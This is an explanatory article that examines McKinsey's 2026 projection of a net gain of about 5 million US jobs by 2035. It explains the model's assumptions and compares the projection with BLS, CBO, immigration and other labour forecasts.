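# McKinsey's projection of US job growth and a changed mix of work by 2035

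## What McKinsey projected, and the terms needed to read it

On September 29, 2026, the McKinsey Global Institute, the research arm of the consulting firm McKinsey & Company, published *Workforce in motion* (Ramírez, Ellingrud and colleagues, 2026). The 82-page study examines how artificial intelligence, other automation and slower forces such as an aging population could change American employment over the next ten years. It concludes that the United States will probably have more jobs in 2035 than today, in a different mix of occupations. Employers would need more people in healthcare, construction and management, and fewer in clerical work, retail and transportation. The five authors are María Jesús Ramírez, Kweilin Ellingrud, Tanguy Catlin, Diego Castresana and Anna Kortis.

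The institute was founded in 1990. According to *Agents, robots, and us* (Yee, Madgavkar and colleagues, 2025), an earlier study from the institute, McKinsey's partners fund all of its work, and no outside business or government commissions any of it. This keeps outside sponsors from influencing the numbers, but the institute is still tied to McKinsey's own business, because the partners who fund it make their money by selling advice, including advice on how to reorganize work. On its *People & Organization* page, the firm offers to help clients redesign their workflows and organize their staff to match. On its *Agentic organization* page, it offers help with talent, operating models and the adoption of AI agents, which are programs that carry out multistep tasks. Strategy advice now makes up less than 20 percent of the firm's global business, according to Hunt Scanlon's *McKinsey Continues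 to Deliver Value; It Just Charges Differently for it Now*, an article in the recruitment trade press, and clients increasingly pay consultants for hands-on support with technology, operations and "workforce transformation" instead.

Ramírez and colleagues find that the coming decade may require "the largest and most sustained workforce transformation in US history". McKinsey sells help with such transformations, so it stands to gain from this finding, and Catlin is both director of the institute and a senior partner of the firm. That interest does not make any particular number wrong, and some of the accompanying advice would earn McKinsey very little. Eric Kutcher, who chairs the firm in North America, and Catlin (2026), in *McKinsey research shows AI creating more jobs than automation displaces*, urge employers to drop degree requirements that no law imposes, which a company can do without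 a consultant. Still, McKinsey's interest is a good reason to check the projection against evidence from sources that do not sell such services.

### The headline figures

McKinsey's main numbers come from its base case, the central set of assumptions in its model. In the base case, automation reduces the demand for labor by the equivalent of about 36 million jobs by 2035. Growth in AI-related industries and the broader economy creates demand for "more than 40 million" jobs over the same period, according to the study's web page. Two *Fortune* articles, *AI will create more jobs than it kills, McKinsey says* (Gioino, 2026) and *McKinsey* (Estrada, 2026), give a more exact figure of about 41 million. Subtracting the 36 million leaves a net gain of about 5 million jobs.

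Ramírez and colleagues also estimate that about 11 million workers would need to change occupations. Their range is 6 million to 16 million, depending on how fast employers adopt automation and how strongly it affects their need for workers. They calculate that 11 million is about 7 percent of current employees, which implies a total of roughly 157 million. The projected net gain in jobs is about 3 percent of that total over a decade.

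The projected net gain is small compared with the number of jobs removed and the number created. If automation removed about 14 percent more jobs than the base case assumes, or if growth created about 12 percent fewer, the gain would disappear. Either error would still leave tens of millions of jobs removed and tens of millions created, so a reader who doubts the projected job growth can still take the projected change in the mix of work seriously.

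| Labor demand by 2035 | Where the change is largest | Pay across all growing or shrinking employment |
|---|---|---|
| Growing | Healthcare; construction; management | Roughly 60% in the top two wage quintiles |
| Shrinking | Office and administrative support; retail and sales; transportation and logistics | More than 70% in the bottom two wage quintiles |

A wage quintile is one fifth of employment when jobs are ranked by pay. Any two quintiles hold 40 percent of all jobs, so both percentages in the table are well above what an even spread would produce. But they are averages over very different kinds of work. Kutcher and Catlin say home health aide jobs will grow, and put 92 percent of healthcare support jobs in the bottom two quintiles.

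The labels in the middle column are also broad. McKinsey sorts civilian work into 22 occupational groups. It takes these groups, with simplified names, from the classification of the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), the federal agency that counts jobs. "Healthcare" in the headline covers two of them, one for practitioners and technicians and one for support staff. Occupations outside the three groups in the top row can also grow. For example, Kutcher and Catlin expect growth in production fabrication, which is factory work.

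### Jobs, occupations and labor demand

An occupation is a kind of work, such as registered nurse. A job is one person's position with one employer. A nurse who leaves one hospital for another changes jobs but stays in the same occupation. A cashier who becomes a home health aide changes job, occupation and occupational group.

The 11 million are people who would have to change occupation. Fewer would have to leave their occupational group. Kutcher and Catlin put that number at an average of 770,000 workers a year, or 7.7 million over ten years. If the two figures cover the same people, about seven in ten would leave their group and the rest would find a different occupation within it. Estrada describes the 770,000 as workers who may need to change occupations each year, but that doesn't fit with a total of 11 million, which would require 1.1 million changes a year.

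By "jobs" in its headline finding, McKinsey means labor demand, the number of workers that employers need. It projects this number in full-time equivalents, so two half-time posts count as one. Employment is the number of people who have work. If a hospital needs 100 full-time nurses but can find only 90, its labor demand is 100 and its employment is 90.

The gap could be large nationally. Ramírez and colleagues expect more jobs in 2035 "but with fewer workers because the population is aging". They may mean a smaller workforce than today's, or fewer workers for each job. Either way, they are not forecasting that more Americans will be working. Their projection could prove exactly right even if employment stayed flat and 5 million advertised jobs went unfilled.

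The 36 million and the 41 million are gross figures, and the 5 million is the net. The same subtraction applies within each occupation. If automation removes 20 of an occupation's 100 jobs and growth adds 25, the occupation ends the decade with 105. A fifth of the original work has gone, but nobody has to leave. If another occupation of 100 jobs loses 30 to automation and gains 10 from growth, it ends with 80, and some of its workers will have to look elsewhere. Both occupations add to the gross total of jobs removed, but only the second produces what McKinsey calls transitioning workers, people who move to a different occupation after demand falls in their own.

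Ramírez and colleagues expect much of the shift to happen within occupations, which is a large part of why 36 million jobs can be removed while only 11 million people change occupation. People who stay in their occupation may still see their work change. More than 70 percent of workers could face some "reinvention" of their work, they estimate, because new tasks may take up more than 15 percent of their time.

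All of these numbers are conditional projections: claims about what follows if certain assumptions hold, rather than predictions of what will happen. Such a projection can be sound even when its assumptions turn out false. In a footnote to the 11 million, Ramírez and colleagues describe their figures as "model outputs under a base set of assumptions, not measurements of observed change". McKinsey produced the range of 6 million to 16 million by varying the pace and effects of automation in the model, whereas statisticians derive the margin of error in an opinion poll from the size of the sample. If the real pace of automation falls outside the values McKinsey tried, the real outcome may fall outside the range too.

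Much of this caution is missing from accounts of the study. In the study, the United States is "likely" to have more jobs. Kutcher and Catlin write in their article that it "will have more jobs by 2035 than today". According to the headline on Gioino's report, AI itself creates more jobs than it eliminates. But Ramírez and colleagues attribute the new demand to several causes, and some of them, such as an aging population and rising living standards, would increase demand even without AI.

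### Two misreadings

Yee and colleagues calculated in November 2025 that existing technology could in theory perform about 57 percent of the hours that Americans work, with software accounting for 44 percentage points and robots for 13. This share is called the automation potential. It includes technology that engineers have demonstrated only in a laboratory, and it leaves out costs, policy choices and the time that installation takes, so it is not a forecast that half of all jobs will disappear.

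Automation adoption is the share of work hours that employers have automated by a given date, and it can trail the potential by decades. Yee and colleagues point out that electricity took more than 30 years to spread. In 2023, only about one company in five ran most of its applications in the cloud, though the technology had been widely available since the mid-2000s. They call their 57 percent figure "not a forecast of job losses" and expect it to need regular updating as technology advances.

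Even hours that employers do automate turn into lost jobs at a much lower rate than one for one. Estrada reports from the 2026 study that AI could automate more than half of US work hours over the next decade. If jobs fell in proportion, nearly 80 million would go. The base case has 36 million, or about 23 percent of current employment. (The comparison is rough, because full-time equivalents and employees are slightly different units.)

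An employer who automates some hours still has to decide what to do with the people who used to work them. If software takes over half the work in an office of ten clerks, the manager can keep five clerks and get the same output, or keep all ten and get twice as much. The better choice depends on whether anyone wants twice as much output.

Ramírez and colleagues give the example of the electronic spreadsheet, which since the late 1970s has done in seconds what used to take an accounting clerk a day. Clerical jobs that consisted of manual calculation disappeared, but accountants remained, and the BLS expects their number to grow faster than average over the next decade. The outlook is worse for clerks, since automation could take on roughly 80 percent of the hours in office and administrative support. Estrada is right that this does not mean 80 percent of the jobs would disappear, and the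 spreadsheet example supports that point. But Kutcher and Catlin still expect this group to lose more jobs than any other.

People can lose their jobs even when the national total grows. In that total, a new job in a Phoenix hospital offsets one lost in a Hartford insurance office, but the person who worked in Hartford may not be able to take the new job. It may require a license that takes years to earn. Phoenix is also far away, which matters because about 76 percent of the growing jobs can't be done remotely, according to Gioino's account of the study.

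Ramírez and colleagues at McKinsey write that millions of people can be out of work even when openings are plentiful, if the openings call for other skills or credentials or are in other places. Gioino quotes their summary: "The next decade's challenge is mobility, not scarcity." The researchers estimate that only about one in seven transitioning workers could move into growing lines of work with little or no retraining.

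The 11 million is therefore an estimate of how many people would need to change occupation, not a forecast of unemployment or a guarantee of new work. Some of them would move directly from one job to the next, and some would never manage the change.

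## How the model turns automated hours into more jobs

Ramírez and colleagues start from the hours that Americans work now and estimate how many of them machines will take over by 2035. They convert part of that total into jobs removed, add the jobs that growth should create, and calculate the net change for each occupation. They leave the details to a technical appendix. The November 2025 study by Yee and colleagues, on which Ramírez and Castresana also worked, describes the early steps, though the 2026 version may differ. The model probably builds on earlier work, since the McKinsey Global Institute had already used "an updated version" of what it calls its future of work model in a report on European labor markets.

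### What machines could do

The model starts with what people do at work. Yee and colleagues divided about 800 occupations into roughly 2,000 activities, using BLS data and O*NET, a public database that describes the tasks in each occupation. For each activity, they identified the human capabilities it requires, such as logical reasoning, navigation or fine motor control, and how skillfully people use them. Then they checked whether existing technology could match that level of skill.

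The automation potential of 57 percent is the share of work hours spent on activities that technology could perform. Of every 100 hours, roughly 65 are nonphysical and 35 are physical. Software could handle 44 of the nonphysical hours, and robots could handle 13 of the physical ones. Of the 21 nonphysical hours left to people, 15 call for social and emotional skills.

The 57 percent estimate is cautious. In an endnote, Yee and colleagues describe it as the late scenario of expert estimates and give 60 to 70 percent for the early scenario, though the higher figures cover work hours worldwide and aren't strictly comparable. AI has also improved since the study came out, so a new measurement would probably exceed 57 percent.

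The estimate could also be too low because Yee and colleagues judged each activity by how people perform it today, and a machine may do it differently, as a dishwasher cleans dishes without hands. But it could be too high because a job also involves deciding what to do next and handling work that falls between the listed activities. Yee and colleagues report that nearly 90 percent of companies say they have invested in AI, but fewer than 40 percent report measurable gains. One explanation they offer is that companies apply AI to single tasks without changing the surrounding process.

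### How much employers would automate

Automation potential is an upper limit, and employers may automate far less, partly because of cost. Yee and colleagues think machines could in theory do almost everything that drivers and machine operators do, but those jobs pay about $42,000 a year, so a replacement has to be cheap. In 2025 an advanced humanoid robot cost between $150,000 and $500,000, and most could run for only two to four hours on a charge. The price would have to fall to between $20,000 and $50,000 before companies bought them in large numbers.

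The 2025 study's midpoint scenario implies that employers will automate about a quarter of all work by 2030, weighted by pay. Yee and colleagues value automation in that scenario at $2.9 trillion a year, which they calculated by multiplying, for each occupation, the number of workers, their pay and the share of work that employers automate. The whole workforce comes to about 161 million full-time equivalents at an average of around $70,000, or roughly $11 trillion in total pay.

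The 2026 study goes much further, projecting in Estrada's account that more than half of work hours could be automated over the decade. A later McKinsey publication makes it possible to check this. *Advancing US economic mobility in the age of AI*, published in November 2026 by the McKinsey Institute for Economic Mobility, another research group within the firm, applies the same projections to Black, Latino and rural workers. Gioino (2026) reports two of its figures in *Black and Latino workers are about 20% likelier than White workers*. Automation could reduce current US work hours by 21 percent by 2035. Of the hours that machines take over, employers would cut 36 percent for Asian workers, 37 percent for White workers, 40 percent for Black workers and 41 percent for Latino workers.

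The national share must lie between those values, probably at about 38 percent. If 21 percent of all hours is 38 percent of the automated hours, then employers automate about 55 percent of all hours, which agrees with "more than half". The 21 percent comes from the September study, according to EconoTimes' *McKinsey says AI may widen US mobility gaps by race* (2026). Because the figures share a source, their agreement confirms how the calculation works but is not evidence that the forecast is right.

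The 55 percent probably measures adoption of automation, because EconoTimes reports that McKinsey compared adoption across racial groups and found it similar. But EconoTimes also refers to "automation-exposed hours", which could mean hours that machines are able to take over, whether or not employers use them. In that case the 55 percent would be another estimate of potential.

If so, McKinsey expects automation to spread quickly. By 2035, employers would have automated almost as many hours as 2025 technology could handle in theory, with about as much of that automation coming between 2030 and 2035 as in the previous five years. This is more plausible because better technology will raise the limit. But the history that Yee and colleagues cite suggests slower adoption, since industrial robots, like electricity, took several decades to spread.

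### Why jobs fall by less than hours

McKinsey divides automated hours into two kinds, displacement and augmentation. Displacement, as EconoTimes defines it, reduces an employer's need for labor. Augmentation supports workers, who use the freed time to produce more or to do something new. Out of every 100 hours worked today, machines take over about 55. Employers stop paying people for 21 of those hours and find other uses for the remaining 34.

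This is how about half of all work hours can be automated while demand for workers falls by only about a fifth. A 21 percent drop from 161 million jobs is about 34 million, close to the 36 million in the base case. Rounding may explain the difference, or McKinsey may also be counting the automation of some of the work that growth adds before 2035. The gap of about 2 million jobs is large relative to the net gain of 5 million.

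McKinsey expects displacement or augmentation depending on the task. Employers are most likely to cut hours where the work is standardized, the result is easy to check and a mistake does little harm. Gioino repeats McKinsey's example, which contrasts answering a routine billing question with adjusting a patient's dose of medication. Estrada adds that in management and law, where judgment and accountability matter, AI is more likely to help people than to replace them. It may also give them new duties, such as checking AI's writing. McKinsey partner Duwain Pinder, quoted by Gioino, says displacement does not differ much between physical and cognitive work.

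Two companies that Yee and colleagues studied show how differently similar technology can affect staffing. A utility that receives more than seven million calls a year now uses AI agents to handle about 40 percent of them. The agents settle more than 80 percent of those calls without a person, so roughly a third of all callers never reach an employee, and the average cost of a call has fallen by half. Unless customers start to call much more often, or the company finds its staff other work, it needs fewer employees. A technology company used agents to rank sales prospects and write to them, which saved its sales staff 30 to 50 percent of their time. The staff spent that time on proposals and negotiation, and the company projects 7 to 12 percent more revenue as a result. The extra selling was worth paying for, so the company kept paying its staff for the hours saved.

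In radiology, augmentation has lasted for years. The number of US radiologists grew by about 3 percent a year between 2017 and 2024, while AI for reading scans advanced rapidly. The Mayo Clinic has increased its radiology staff by more than half since 2016 and uses hundreds of AI models. But Yee and colleagues chose these cases as illustrations, and radiology is a favorable one because errors are dangerous and hospitals wanted more scans read. The radiology example can't be used to estimate what share of automated hours employers across the economy will keep.

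Sorting hours by type of task is also a problem because a task can require careful judgment without anyone wanting more of it. If a lawyer can review a contract in half the time, the number of contracts doesn't double. The firm may find the lawyer other work, or it may employ fewer lawyers. McKinsey's criteria are a reasonable guide to which tasks an employer would trust to a machine, but a weaker guide to how many people the employer will then need.

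The 34 hours amount to about 55 million full-time jobs, roughly one and a half times the 36 million that McKinsey removes, and McKinsey assumes that employers will keep paying for all of those hours. New tasks would fill some of the time. Ramírez and colleagues expect that more than 70 percent of workers could have new tasks taking up over 15 percent of their time, or at least a tenth of all hours. Most of the rest would have to go into producing more. If employers instead cut just a tenth of the 34 hours, about 5 million more jobs would be lost, which would erase the whole net gain.

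### Where the new demand comes from

Ramírez and colleagues list four factors behind their estimates. The first is that automation doesn't remove jobs one for one, which limits the losses. The other three produce the 41 million new jobs.

The 2025 study did not address whether new demand would absorb displaced workers, which Yee and colleagues called "a question beyond the scope of this research". McKinsey described an older method for answering it in an interview excerpted in Job Market Monitor's *future of work between 75 million and 375 million people* (2018). It subtracted the jobs that machines might take from the demand that seven "catalysts" would add. One catalyst was a change in energy sources, which would require new electricity grids. Another was that childcare, cleaning and cooking would shift from unpaid work at home to paid jobs. The 2026 projection uses the same basic approach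 with a different list of sources of demand.

On the 2026 list, an aging population and rising living standards increase demand in what Ramírez and colleagues call the "human economy", meaning jobs that are often harder to automate and that already have, or could soon have, too few workers. The data on aging are good because statisticians can already count nearly everyone who will be over 65 in 2035. How many workers they will need is less certain, because it depends on how much care each person receives and who pays for it.

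The rise in living standards is an assumption. If incomes rise, people will probably spend some of the money on services that other people provide. But part of the expected rise in incomes would come from AI, through higher productivity, and that money would have to reach households that spend it on such services. If most of it went to a small number of investors, demand for home care or restaurant meals would grow by less.

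McKinsey expects the AI boom and the need to modernize infrastructure to add jobs in the "physical economy" and the "tech economy". The data show that companies are building data centers now, but the construction jobs end when a building is finished, so the 2035 projection depends on construction continuing or other projects taking its place. In job advertisements, demand for what McKinsey calls AI fluency, the ability to use and manage AI tools, has risen elevenfold since 2022, according to Ramírez and colleagues. Much of this growth, though, consists of new requirements for existing kinds of work. In the 2025 study, three-quarters of the demand for AI skills came from computing, management, and business and finance. An advertisement for an accountant who can use AI is evidence that the job has changed, but doesn't necessarily mean there are more jobs overall.

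Last, Ramírez and colleagues expect AI to create jobs "that we cannot yet imagine", as electricity and other general-purpose technologies did when they reshaped many industries. Nobody can have data on the number of these jobs, so the argument rests on precedent, though a respectable one. Citing research by the economist Jeffrey Lin, Yee and colleagues observe that new kinds of work have appeared faster than technology has replaced old ones. They add that there is "no certainty that AI will follow the same pattern". One reason for doubt is that AI, unlike a power loom, can also learn many of the new tasks.

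It would therefore be useful to know how many of the 41 million jobs belong to this last group. If one in eight do, the net gain consists entirely of jobs that nobody can yet describe.

### The balance for each occupation

With both estimates, McKinsey can compare the jobs removed and created in each occupation. Suppose 100 clerks handle hospital bills, software displaces half of their hours, and an older population generates 20 percent more bills. Automation removes 50 jobs. The extra bills would otherwise add 20, but software would presumably handle half of that work too, so growth adds only 10 and 60 clerks remain. A model that didn't account for automation of the extra work would put the total at 70, and would overstate demand wherever the growing work is easy to automate.

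Nationally, automation removes 36 million jobs and 11 million people change occupation. The difference of 25 million is the amount of work, measured in jobs, that machines take over and that growth in the same occupation replaces. It is not a count of affected workers who stay in their occupations.

If growth creates 41 million jobs and 25 million of them only replace jobs lost in the same occupation, about 16 million remain. Growing occupations would then add about 16 million jobs and shrinking ones would lose about 11 million, for a net gain of 5 million. This assumes that each net job lost means one worker has to move to another occupation. If McKinsey's count of those workers already leaves out people who will retire, the shrinking occupations would lose more than 11 million jobs.

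The projected change in hours differs between racial and ethnic groups because they hold different mixes of jobs. Gioino reports that if each group keeps its present mix, total hours worked would grow by 1.4 percent for Latino workers, 2.1 percent for Black workers, 3.4 percent for White workers and 5.8 percent for Asian workers. These figures come from the same model and are consistent with a national gain of about 3 percent.

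### How much error the gain can absorb

The table shows how far off each assumption would have to be for the net gain to disappear. Each row changes one assumption and holds the others constant. The last two rows use the shares calculated above from the figures Gioino reports.

| Assumption | Base case | Value at which the net gain disappears |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs that growth creates | 41 million | 36 million (12% lower) |
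| Jobs that automation removes | 36 million | 41 million (14% higher) |
| Share of work hours that employers automate by 2035 | About 55% | About 63% |
| Share of automated hours that employers cut | About 38% | About 43% |

An error of 6.5 percent in both totals would erase the gain if unfavorable, or double it to 10 million if favorable. The last row is perhaps the most worrying, because it would be remarkable if anyone could predict the national average for 2035 more precisely than to within five percentage points, which is the gap McKinsey finds between Asian and Latino workers today.

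Errors in McKinsey's estimates of jobs removed and jobs created would be linked. If AI spreads more slowly than McKinsey expects, employers will remove fewer jobs, but the building boom may also end sooner and incomes may rise less. If it spreads faster, employers will remove more jobs, but higher productivity will also create more demand. In both cases the errors partly cancel. They would add up if AI became good at the work McKinsey expects to grow, because employers would then remove more jobs and create fewer.

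The estimate of how many workers must change occupation is even more sensitive, which helps explain why McKinsey's range is as wide as 6 million to 16 million. If an occupation loses 30 jobs to automation and gains 10 from growth, 20 people have to leave. If automation removes 10 percent more jobs, the occupation loses 33 and 23 people have to leave, an increase of 15 percent.

At the upper end of McKinsey's range, 5 million more people leave their occupations than in the base case, which could eliminate the projected net gain in jobs. For each of these people, automation must have removed at least one more job, or growth must have created one fewer. If growth still creates 41 million jobs, automation would have to remove at least 41 million, leaving no net gain. McKinsey may assume that faster automation also creates more jobs, in which case some of the gain would survive. Otherwise, the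 claim that there will be more jobs in 2035 holds in the base case but fails at the upper end. By the same reasoning, the gain would be 10 million or more at the lower end.

### More jobs, fewer workers

The model counts the workers employers would need, whether or not enough people are available, so it can project more jobs even if there are fewer workers.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 160 million full-time workers fill 160 million jobs today. In 2035 employers want 165 million workers, but retirements have cut the supply to 158 million. Labor demand has risen by 5 million, employment has fallen by 2 million, and at least 7 million jobs are unfilled.

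When a nurse retires, the supply of workers falls by one, and demand for other nurses rises as the retired nurse grows older. McKinsey counts this added demand toward its 41 million, so part of the projected job growth comes from aging, which also makes the jobs hard to fill. However, retirement can let an occupation shrink without anyone having to retrain, if enough people leave it at the end of their careers.

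A shortage of millions of workers would be unlikely to last a decade. Employers would raise pay, which would persuade some older people to keep working and draw other people into the workforce. Higher pay would also raise prices, so some customers would buy less and demand for labor would fall toward the supply. Some employers would automate work that had been too cheap to be worth automating, adding to the 36 million. More immigration could fill part of the gap, if the government allowed it. Some work, such as helping people who can no longer bathe alone, might not get done.

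For these reasons, the 5 million is best read as an estimate of how many more workers employers would want if enough were available. The BLS projects actual employment, which the supply of workers limits, so a BLS forecast of slower growth would not by itself contradict McKinsey's.

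## Other forecasts for 2035, and how past ones turned out

The Bureau of Labor Statistics published its own ten-year outlook, *Employment Projections* (2026), about a month before McKinsey's study came out. The bureau projects that total employment will rise from 170.3 million in 2025 to 176.2 million in 2035, a gain of 5.9 million jobs, or 3.5 percent. Employment grew 10.9 percent in the previous decade. McKinsey projects a net gain of 5 million jobs, or about 3 percent. Its total is smaller, partly because it counts full-time equivalents.

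The similarity is mostly a coincidence rather than independent confirmation, because the BLS total depends on how many people will be available to work.

### How BLS arrives at 5.9 million

BLS first projects the size of each age group and the share of each that will work or look for work, which gives the labor force. It then models output, spending and productivity for the whole economy, assuming full employment in 2035. Next it divides the output among industries and works out how many workers each industry needs. Finally, it splits each industry's jobs among occupations, starting from the industry's present mix and adjusting for trends.

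The total depends almost entirely on the labor force. BLS's *Labor supply and factors affecting productivity* (2025), a table from the previous edition, has the labor force growing by 5.4 million between 2024 and 2034, while unemployment barely moves, from 4.0 to 4.1 percent. The number of people with work therefore rises by 5.0 million. The same edition's headline figure, in BLS's *Employment Projections* (2025), was 5.2 million new jobs. (Jobs and people don't match exactly, because some people hold two jobs.)

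BLS says it "does not project an overall labor shortage or surplus", so its total is not evidence on whether AI will leave enough work for everyone. If AI made a third of all clerks redundant, this method would still count them as employed elsewhere.

BLS also assumes that technology will advance at its historical pace. It says that if AI raised productivity equally in every industry, output would be higher and employment the same. An uneven effect would move jobs between industries, but BLS has no data for estimating such differences and considers any guess too speculative. However, it adjusts its projections for individual occupations where it finds convincing evidence of a lasting change. The new edition projects that AI will reduce the need for office staff and salespeople and increase it for data scientists, whose number is projected to grow by 34.6 percent.

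The agency acknowledges that its methods are "unlikely to yield reasonable results" if technology advances much faster than it has in the past.

### Similar totals, different amounts of change

BLS and McKinsey agree on much of the direction of change but disagree about its size. Both expect healthcare to grow and office and administrative support to lose more jobs than any other occupational group. BLS projects that office support will shrink by 4.0 percent, or 752,100 jobs, over the decade. McKinsey expects about 770,000 workers to leave their occupational group every year.

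The comparison is a little unfair to BLS, since a group's net loss can hide declining occupations within it. But BLS also expects small declines elsewhere, of 1.4 percent in sales and 0.4 percent in production work. It projects 3.1 percent growth in the transportation and warehousing industry, where online shopping creates deliveries, whereas McKinsey expects some of the largest losses in transportation and logistics occupations.

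BLS and McKinsey project similar net job gains but differ on how much the mix of occupations will change. BLS extends past trends, in which most occupations change slowly, while McKinsey projects large losses and large gains that nearly cancel.

BLS's projection also includes a good deal of automation, in the form of productivity growth. In the 2024–34 edition, output per hour in private business outside farming rises by 1.7 percent a year, as it did in the previous decade. Over ten years that adds up to 19 percent, so businesses could produce today's output with about 16 percent fewer hours. Sixteen percent of McKinsey's total of roughly 157 million workers is about 25 million jobs.

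McKinsey's 36 million is less extraordinary than it sounds, because perhaps 25 million jobs' worth of work would disappear at the historical pace, and the economy has replaced such losses before. Between 2014 and 2024, productivity grew enough that the same output took 15 or 16 percent fewer hours, and employers still added 19 million people to their payrolls.

Cutting 36 million jobs while keeping output the same would take productivity growth of about 2.5 percent a year. It would take faster growth if workers used the time machines save them to produce more, as McKinsey expects. Official forecasters expect slower growth. BLS assumed 1.9 percent a year in its 2022–32 edition and has since lowered the figure. The Congressional Budget Office (CBO), which supplies Congress with economic forecasts, projects that productivity will grow faster as generative AI spreads (CBO 2026), but the boost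 is only 0.1 percentage point, according to a summary from the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a think tank.

Productivity growth is one of the better early tests of the McKinsey projection. If output per hour is still growing by 1.7 percent a year at the end of the decade, automation is probably not happening on the scale McKinsey projects.

### Will there be fewer workers?

Ramírez and colleagues expect aging to leave fewer workers in 2035, but BLS expects the labor force to grow by 5.5 million, from 170.8 million people in 2025 to 176.3 million in 2035. That would be enough to fill McKinsey's 5 million additional jobs.

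Aging slows this growth. In the BLS projection, the share of people aged 16 and over who work or look for work falls from 62.4 to 61.1 percent. If it stayed at 62.4 percent, the labor force of 2035 would be almost 4 million larger. The share falls because more of the population will be in the oldest groups, where few people work, and not because people will retire earlier. BLS expects people aged 55 to 64 and people over 65 to work more than they do now.

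BLS projects that the labor force will still grow because there will be 5.5 million more workers between 25 and 54. It also projects 2 million fewer workers under 25 and 2 million more over 55, which cancel out.

CBO's population figures are similar. *The Demographic Outlook* (2026) projects that the population will grow by an average of 0.3 percent a year over the next decade. The number of people aged 65 or older grows by 1.6 percent a year through 2036, and the 25-to-54 group by 0.5 percent. CBO's *The Economic Outlook for 2026 to 2036 in 17 Slides* (2026) projects a smaller fall in participation than BLS does, to 61.9 percent in 2036.

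Aging alone does not shrink the workforce in either agency's projections, but a long collapse in immigration could. CBO expects deaths to exceed births from 2030, so all population growth after that would come from immigration. The Economic Policy Institute's *U.S.-born labor force will shrink over the next decade* likewise projects that the US-born population between 20 and 64 will fall every year.

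CBO estimated net immigration, arrivals minus departures, at 410,000 people in 2025. It expects the number to rise to about 1.2 million a year by the 2030s, close to the average from 1990 to 2021. These projections reflect policies in place in September 2025, and newer estimates are much lower. AEI's *Macroeconomic Implications of Immigration Flows, 2025–2028* (2026), by Stan Veuger, Wendy Edelberg and Tara Watson, puts net migration in 2026 between −890,000 and −340,000. At the midpoint of that range, the US population would shrink in 2026. *How Historic US Population Decline, Fueled by Trump, Could Impact Americans* (Gooding, 2026) reports that the same researchers think net migration was already negative in 2025, by 70,000 to 260,000 people.

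Other modelers disagree even about the current year. Penn Wharton Budget Model's *The Demographic, Economic, and Conventional Budget Outlook, 2026-2056* (2026), from a research group at the University of Pennsylvania, projects population growth of 0.47 percent in 2026. Births minus deaths account for 0.20 percentage points of that, and the rest is net migration of roughly 900,000 people.

By a rough calculation, the workforce would stop growing or shrink if net immigration stayed at or below about 300,000 a year for ten years. The Economic Policy Institute says that 75 to 80 percent of immigrants are between 20 and 64. If about four in five of those work or look for work, every 100 net migrants add about 60 people to the workforce. To cancel the growth of 5.5 million that BLS projects, net immigration would have to fall short of the agency's assumption by about 900,000 people a year. The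 300,000 figure assumes that BLS expects roughly as much immigration as CBO does.

The estimates for 2025 and 2026 are well below that level, so Ramírez and colleagues could turn out to be right about fewer workers. But the main cause would be immigration policy, which a later government can change, rather than aging. According to Fortune (2026), the National Foundation for American Policy, a research group, calculated that lower immigration could leave the country with up to 15.7 million fewer workers by 2035. Subtracting even half of that from the BLS projection would make the workforce smaller than it is today.

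Low immigration also reduces the number of new jobs needed to keep unemployment steady. Gooding reports that the economy may have needed as many as 243,000 a month in early 2025. The estimate for 2026 is 25,000. McKinsey's 5 million jobs come to about 42,000 a month, so if the number needed stayed at 25,000 for a decade, McKinsey's projected demand would exceed the supply of workers by about 2 million.

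### Forecasts of large losses

Some forecasters expect a much worse decade. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said in a May 2025 interview that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years and raise unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent. He reasoned that AI could soon do the research, analysis and coding that companies give to junior staff, and that employers would stop hiring people once they saw the savings. In a labor force of 171 million, those unemployment rates would leave 17 million to 34 million people out of work.

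In October 2025, Senator Bernie Sanders's minority staff on the Senate Health, Education, Labor, and Pensions Committee estimated that AI and automation could replace nearly 100 million US jobs over ten years. They asked ChatGPT to judge, from job descriptions in a federal database, how much of each occupation machines could take over, so the figure is closer to an estimate of automation potential than to a forecast of unemployment. It does not account for jobs that growth might create. McKinsey's own estimate of automation potential, 57 percent of work hours, would equal about 90 million jobs if all those hours were automated and jobs fell in proportion.

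Economists at the investment bank Goldman Sachs were much less alarmed. In August 2025 they estimated that wide adoption of AI would displace 6 to 7 percent of American workers and raise unemployment about half a percentage point above its usual level during the transition. They expected most of the displaced workers to find other work fairly soon. The share displaced is close to the 7 percent of employees who have to change occupation in McKinsey's base case.

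CBO's forecast shows no sign of an AI shock. It has unemployment reaching 4.6 percent in 2026 and falling to 4.2 percent by 2032. This offers limited reassurance, because CBO designs its long-range forecasts to return to its estimate of the normal unemployment rate, which is 4.2 percent.

Of these forecasts, Amodei's is the most serious challenge to McKinsey's because it concerns the speed of job losses, while McKinsey's totals cover a full decade. Suppose automation removed all 36 million jobs in the first five years, while growth created its 41 million evenly over ten. Halfway through, the economy would have lost 36 million jobs and gained about 20 million. The shortfall of 15 or 16 million would be a tenth of current employment, enough on its own to bring unemployment into Amodei's range. The net gain by 2035 could still be 5 million, as McKinsey projects.

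Job losses and job creation probably would not speed up together. AI has little effect on how quickly an aging population's need for care grows, and power lines take years to approve and build. Higher productivity would create some demand sooner by lowering prices and raising incomes, but people who have just lost their jobs spend less.

### How fast employers can change

People who expect a fast transition argue that AI could spread faster than electricity did. To use electricity, a factory needed new wiring, new machines and often a new building, whereas an office can receive a better AI model overnight through software it already uses. AI may also help with the reorganization that slowed earlier technologies, by writing the code that connects it to a company's old systems. New companies can start with few employees and undercut established ones that adapt slowly. And if AI speeds up AI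 research, employers in 2030 will have far more capable models to choose from than they do today.

McKinsey has moved somewhat closer to this view. In November 2025, the McKinsey Global Institute wrote that adoption "may take decades". In its base case ten months later, employers automate more than half of current work hours by 2035.

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) do not deny that AI will be transformative, but they argue that the speed of human and organizational change will limit the pace more than progress in AI itself. They reject the belief, which they attribute to many AI chief executives, that superintelligence will remove these obstacles. They want better evidence on how quickly AI spreads and what slows it, and have founded a research organization to collect it. Narayanan and Kapoor made an earlier version of the argument in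 *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, where "normal" technologies include electricity and the internet, which changed nearly every kind of work.

The obstacles they have in mind exist at any large employer. A hospital that buys a system for reading scans still has to work out who is responsible for a missed tumor, how the insurer will pay and what the radiologists should do with the time saved. People would still have to settle these questions if the model were more capable, although they may be keener to do so.

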